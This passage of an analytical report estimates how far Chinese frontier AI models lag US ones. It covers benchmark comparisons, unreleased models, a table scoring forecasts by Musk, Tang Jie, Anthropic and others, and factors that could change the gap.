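An increase of about that size is plausible if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing and its releases slow down as The Business Times reported. Suppose each new model matches a US model that is four months old. If releases are six months apart, the lag grows from four months to ten before the next launch and averages seven. If they are 12 months apart, it grows to 16 and averages ten. Releases from other Chinese labs would fill some of the gaps between Moonshot's.

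### Models that US labs haven't released

All these lags are based mainly on models that the public can use. US labs have stronger ones in development or under restricted access, so the distance between the labs themselves is probably greater:

lag between labs = public lag + time the US lab held its model back − time the Chinese lab held its model back

Epoch's data lists 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3, almost four months before the model's release in April 2025. Counting from the earlier date would add almost four months to the lag of a Chinese model that matched o3.

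Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had not released publicly when K3 launched, is a more recent example. CAISI tested a preview version, which scored 57.2% on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in that comparison, scored 40.7%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Including Mythos nearly doubles the US lead, from 19 points to 36. But on PortBench, Mythos was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5, so the effect of including it depends heavily on the task.

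When K3 came within weeks of Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, according to Axios. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, and concerns about misuse may also start to delay what they publish. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing with outside partners, although customers could already use the model through Zhipu's own service.

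## Forecasts of a matching Chinese model within about a year

In October 2026 a Chinese model probably passed Fable 5's June level on one broad index, earlier than most forecasters had expected. Chinese models still do much worse on at least one hard test of professional work, and none has matched the best US model available at the time. Most of the forecasts were about the easier task of matching a model that was already out.

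### The June exchange

On 18 June 2026 an X user asked Teortaxes, an independent AI researcher, when Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Fable. Teortaxes estimated the gap at seven months, to which Musk replied "Probably Q1" and Tang Jie replied "won't take that long" (财联社, *中国大模型何时能达Fable级别？*, 2026).

Only Teortaxes explained the estimate, and 华尔街见闻's *网友提问“中国大模型何时达到Fable级别？* (2026) reported the reasoning. Teortaxes placed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and dated the preview version of Mythos, the more powerful model behind Fable 5, to early February. On that basis, Teortaxes expected a Chinese model to match the full Fable in November or December. Seven months from early February is early September, so the later window presumably allows for the time between the preview and the finished model.

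Musk didn't explain his date. He thought catching up on benchmarks was relatively easy, but catching up in "true usefulness" by the first quarter would be impressive. In his view, Anthropic concentrates on real intelligence, which shows up more in its revenue than in its test scores. GLM-5.2's results fit his distinction. It scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, against 75.1 for Opus 4.8, but 13 against 26 on the harder SWE-Marathon.

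Tang didn't give a date, but the end-of-2026 deadline that Shen reported is the natural reading of his reply, because the first quarter starts on 1 January. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* interpreted his reply as referring to a model on par with Mythos. That would be harder to achieve than matching Fable 5, because Fable 5 has guardrails that restrict some of Mythos's hacking ability.

Both men run companies that compete with Anthropic. Tang also had investors to consider, since Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January and has announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai. Its market value had risen from $7 billion to about $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI (2026).

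The three answers differ less than they seem to. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese models lag by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Counting from Fable 5's release in June, the average lag would put a matching Chinese model in January 2027, within the quarter Musk forecast. The shortest lag would put it in October 2026 and the longest in August 2027. Musk's forecast therefore implies an ordinary lag, and Tang's implies a short one.

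### What officials, rivals and researchers expected

A month earlier, on 14 May, Anthropic estimated in *2028* (2026) that the US frontier was "at least several months ahead" of the top Chinese models, though it called such estimates uncertain. It also forecast that the United States could have a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 if Washington tightened chip controls and stopped distillation. Its main argument is that an advantage in computing compounds, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and its models then help build their successors.

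Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it calls for in the paper. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accused the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". But Anthropic's estimate for May was in line with independent measurements, including the four-month gap that Edwards and Emberson found for open-weight models. Its forecast for 2028 is much harder to separate from the policy it wants.

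US officials disagreed about how soon China could match Mythos. In April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a "step function change" and said that after such a jump "it's very difficult to catch up", according to The Edge Singapore. *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) reported on 7 June that, by recent estimates, Beijing would have a model comparable to Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber in at most six to 12 months. Counting from the article's date, that means by some point between December 2026 and June 2027.

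Moonshot then released Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it performed "competitively" with Fable 5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported that analysts hadn't expected such a powerful Chinese model until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", summarised in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. ChinaTalk was more cautious, expecting a Chinese equal to Mythos "soon" and acknowledging that Tang might be off by a few months.

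State of AI made a more demanding prediction, that a Chinese lab would overtake the US labs on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena or the Artificial Analysis index. A win on a narrow subtask wouldn't count, and the result would have to hold up through routine updates to the leaderboard. The prediction is due for grading in October 2026.

### Overtaking, and making the chips

At the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the US leaders within three to five years at under 20%. One speaker suggested even this might be "highly optimistic", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). A 20% chance over three to five years works out to about 4% to 7% a year if the chance is the same each year. The speakers presumably thought overtaking was less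 likely in the early years than in the later ones, since China's chip supply should improve.

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was pessimistic because Chinese labs lacked computing power. He said that US labs had ten to 100 times as much, and that serving customers already took up most of what Chinese labs had, leaving little for risky research. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He cited China's record in electric vehicles and thought a Chinese company could lead the world in AI in three to five years, but said China had to improve its chipmaking and take more risks in research.

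Tang spoke at the same summit and warned that the gap "may in fact be widening", because US labs had many models they hadn't released. What he said five months later is consistent with that warning, since a Chinese lab could match Fable 5 by December while Anthropic builds something much better in private. Eric Xu of Huawei, which would sell many Chinese developers the chips to move faster, made a related point in September. He said that perhaps only the US labs knew how good their models were, and that Chinese developers might need to speed up, according to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026).

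Musk's forecasts are compatible in the same way. In September 2026 he guessed that China would need two or three years to overcome its chipmaking limits, which means late 2028 to late 2029. In his June forecast, he didn't say whose chips a lab would use. K3 was reportedly trained on an Nvidia cluster, so a Chinese lab could match an American model before China overcomes those limits.

### How the forecasts have done

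| Forecast | Made | Target | Deadline | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI | 2025 | Chinese lab tops a major overall leaderboard | October 2026 | Missed, by 3 points on one index |
| AGI-Next speakers | January 2026 | Overtaking the US leaders (under 20% likely) | 2029 to 2031 | Too early to score |
| Bessent | April 2026 | Catching up with Mythos is "very difficult" | None | Weakened by one security test |
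| Anthropic | May 2026 | US lead of 12 to 24 months if policy tightens | 2028 | Too early to score |
| Estimates in Nickel and Miller | June 2026 | Equal to Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber | December 2026 to June 2027 | Open, but close on one security test |
| Teortaxes | June 2026 | Equal to Fable | November to December 2026 | Probably met early on one index |
| Tang | June 2026 | Equal to Fable 5 | End of 2026, as reported | Probably met on one index, not in professional work |
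| Musk | June 2026 | Equal to Fable 5, ideally in real use | End of March 2027 | Too cautious on the index, open on usefulness |
| Musk | September 2026 | China solves its chipmaking limits | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Too early to score |

Artificial Analysis changed its index test between August and October, so the scores from those two months are hard to compare directly. In August, K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60, just below Fable 5's 62, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. Willison (2026) reported that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 55 on 23 October, 2 points more than the updated Fable 5.1 and 3 fewer than Claude Opus 5.5.

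K3.1 Pro's 55 comes from a later version of the index than K3's 60, so the lower score doesn't show a decline. GLM-5.2 had 53 points in August but only 34 on the later version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*. The only fair comparison is between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 is at least as good as Fable 5, a Chinese model passed Fable 5's June level between four and five months after Fable 5 came out. That is near the short end of Epoch's range and more than two months ahead of the deadline in Shen's report.

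Chinese models are much further behind on professional work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests AI agents on tax work, and an attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the grading criteria. Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of its attempts. The best Chinese model, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, passed 1.6%, GLM-5.3 passed 0.4% and K3 passed none. Such work is close to what Musk seems to have meant by usefulness. However, K3 isn't Moonshot's latest model, and the test may particularly suit Anthropic's models, since GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index but passed only half as many of the tax attempts.

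Willison quoted a result from Anthropic's security team, which tested GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. The model took full control of the target program's execution in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. If the team tried each task once, that is four successes against six, and a difference that small could easily be luck. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, so catching up on this skill was evidently easier than Bessent suggested. One test can't establish that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos at hacking, let alone at everything else.

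Fedasiuk's title was roughly right about the Intelligence Index in July but wrong about the harder tests. State of AI's prediction failed by a small margin. K3 took first place in front-end coding, but the prediction excluded narrow wins like that one.

### Why matching Fable 5 doesn't mean catching up

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had been rising by about 14 points a year. A Chinese lab that matches a US model after a delay is therefore behind the latest one by

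gap in points = 14 × delay in months / 12

If a Chinese model first reaches the June 2026 frontier in March 2027, at the end of Musk's window, the delay will be nine months and the gap will be 10.5 ECI points. That is more than the 8 points that Edwards and Emberson describe as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. K3.1 Pro's delay of four and a half months equals about 5 points if the ECI matches the Artificial Analysis index, which it may not.

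To match the best US model a year from now, a Chinese lab has to close the existing gap and keep up with US progress over the coming year. Starting 8 points behind, it would need to gain 22 points while the US labs gained 14, which means improving more than one and a half times as fast. Chinese models haven't sustained anything close to that pace since 2023. Their lag has varied but has never reached zero.

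Chinese labs would have to improve more if US progress sped up. At twice the old pace, a nine-month delay would mean a gap of 21 points, and a lab starting 8 points behind would need to gain 36 points in a year to catch up.

METR calculated in November 2026 that OpenAI's prediction error was falling seven times as fast as before, which is a sign of such a speed-up. This doesn't imply a gain of 98 ECI points a year, because nobody has published a reliable way to convert the error into ECI points. A doubling is only an illustration, but it seems a more sensible planning assumption than a return to the old trend.

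*Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic made more than eight months' worth of progress in the two months before Mythos Preview. Eight months of progress at the old pace is about 9 points, so a Chinese lab that was 8 points behind before such a jump would be about 17 points behind after it if its own models hadn't improved. Progress at the frontier comes in jumps like this one, so a forecast that looks right can look badly wrong two months later.

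### What would change the date

Some developments would shorten the wait:

- More gains from post-training. Zhipu raised its Intelligence Index score from 53 to 60 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without training a new model from scratch, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This took about two months. If there is more to gain this way, a lab can keep up for a while without a large pre-training cluster.
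- Continued access to foreign chips and to US models' answers. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, in which Chinese labs catch up or even overtake, starts from policymakers leaving both open.
- Moving customers to Ascend. This would free some of the computing that, in Lin's account, daily demand takes away from research.
- A slowdown in US releases. If American labs held their best models back for safety reasons, the public target would rise more slowly, though the private one might not.

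Others would lengthen it:

- The US rule on overseas data centres. If it delayed a Chinese lab's next major release by six months, the lab would lose another 7 points to the frontier at the old pace.
- Tighter limits on access to US models. In June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both worldwide for a time. A Chinese lab couldn't have distilled either model while it was offline.
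- Fewer easy gains from size. K3 was by far the largest open-weight model when it came out. Mowshowitz called this a great move in *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, but one that Moonshot won't be able to repeat for a while.
- AI that speeds up AI research. If Anthropic is right that the advantage compounds, the labs with the best models and the most chips will benefit first.

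Beijing could also delay or prevent a release. Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Three of ChinaTalk's writers put the chance of an ordinary release for a Chinese equal of Mythos at 20%, 35% and 45%. The main alternatives were a staged release, with ministries and large companies getting access first, and the state keeping the model secret. In either case, a Chinese lab could meet one of these deadlines without outsiders being able to confirm it.
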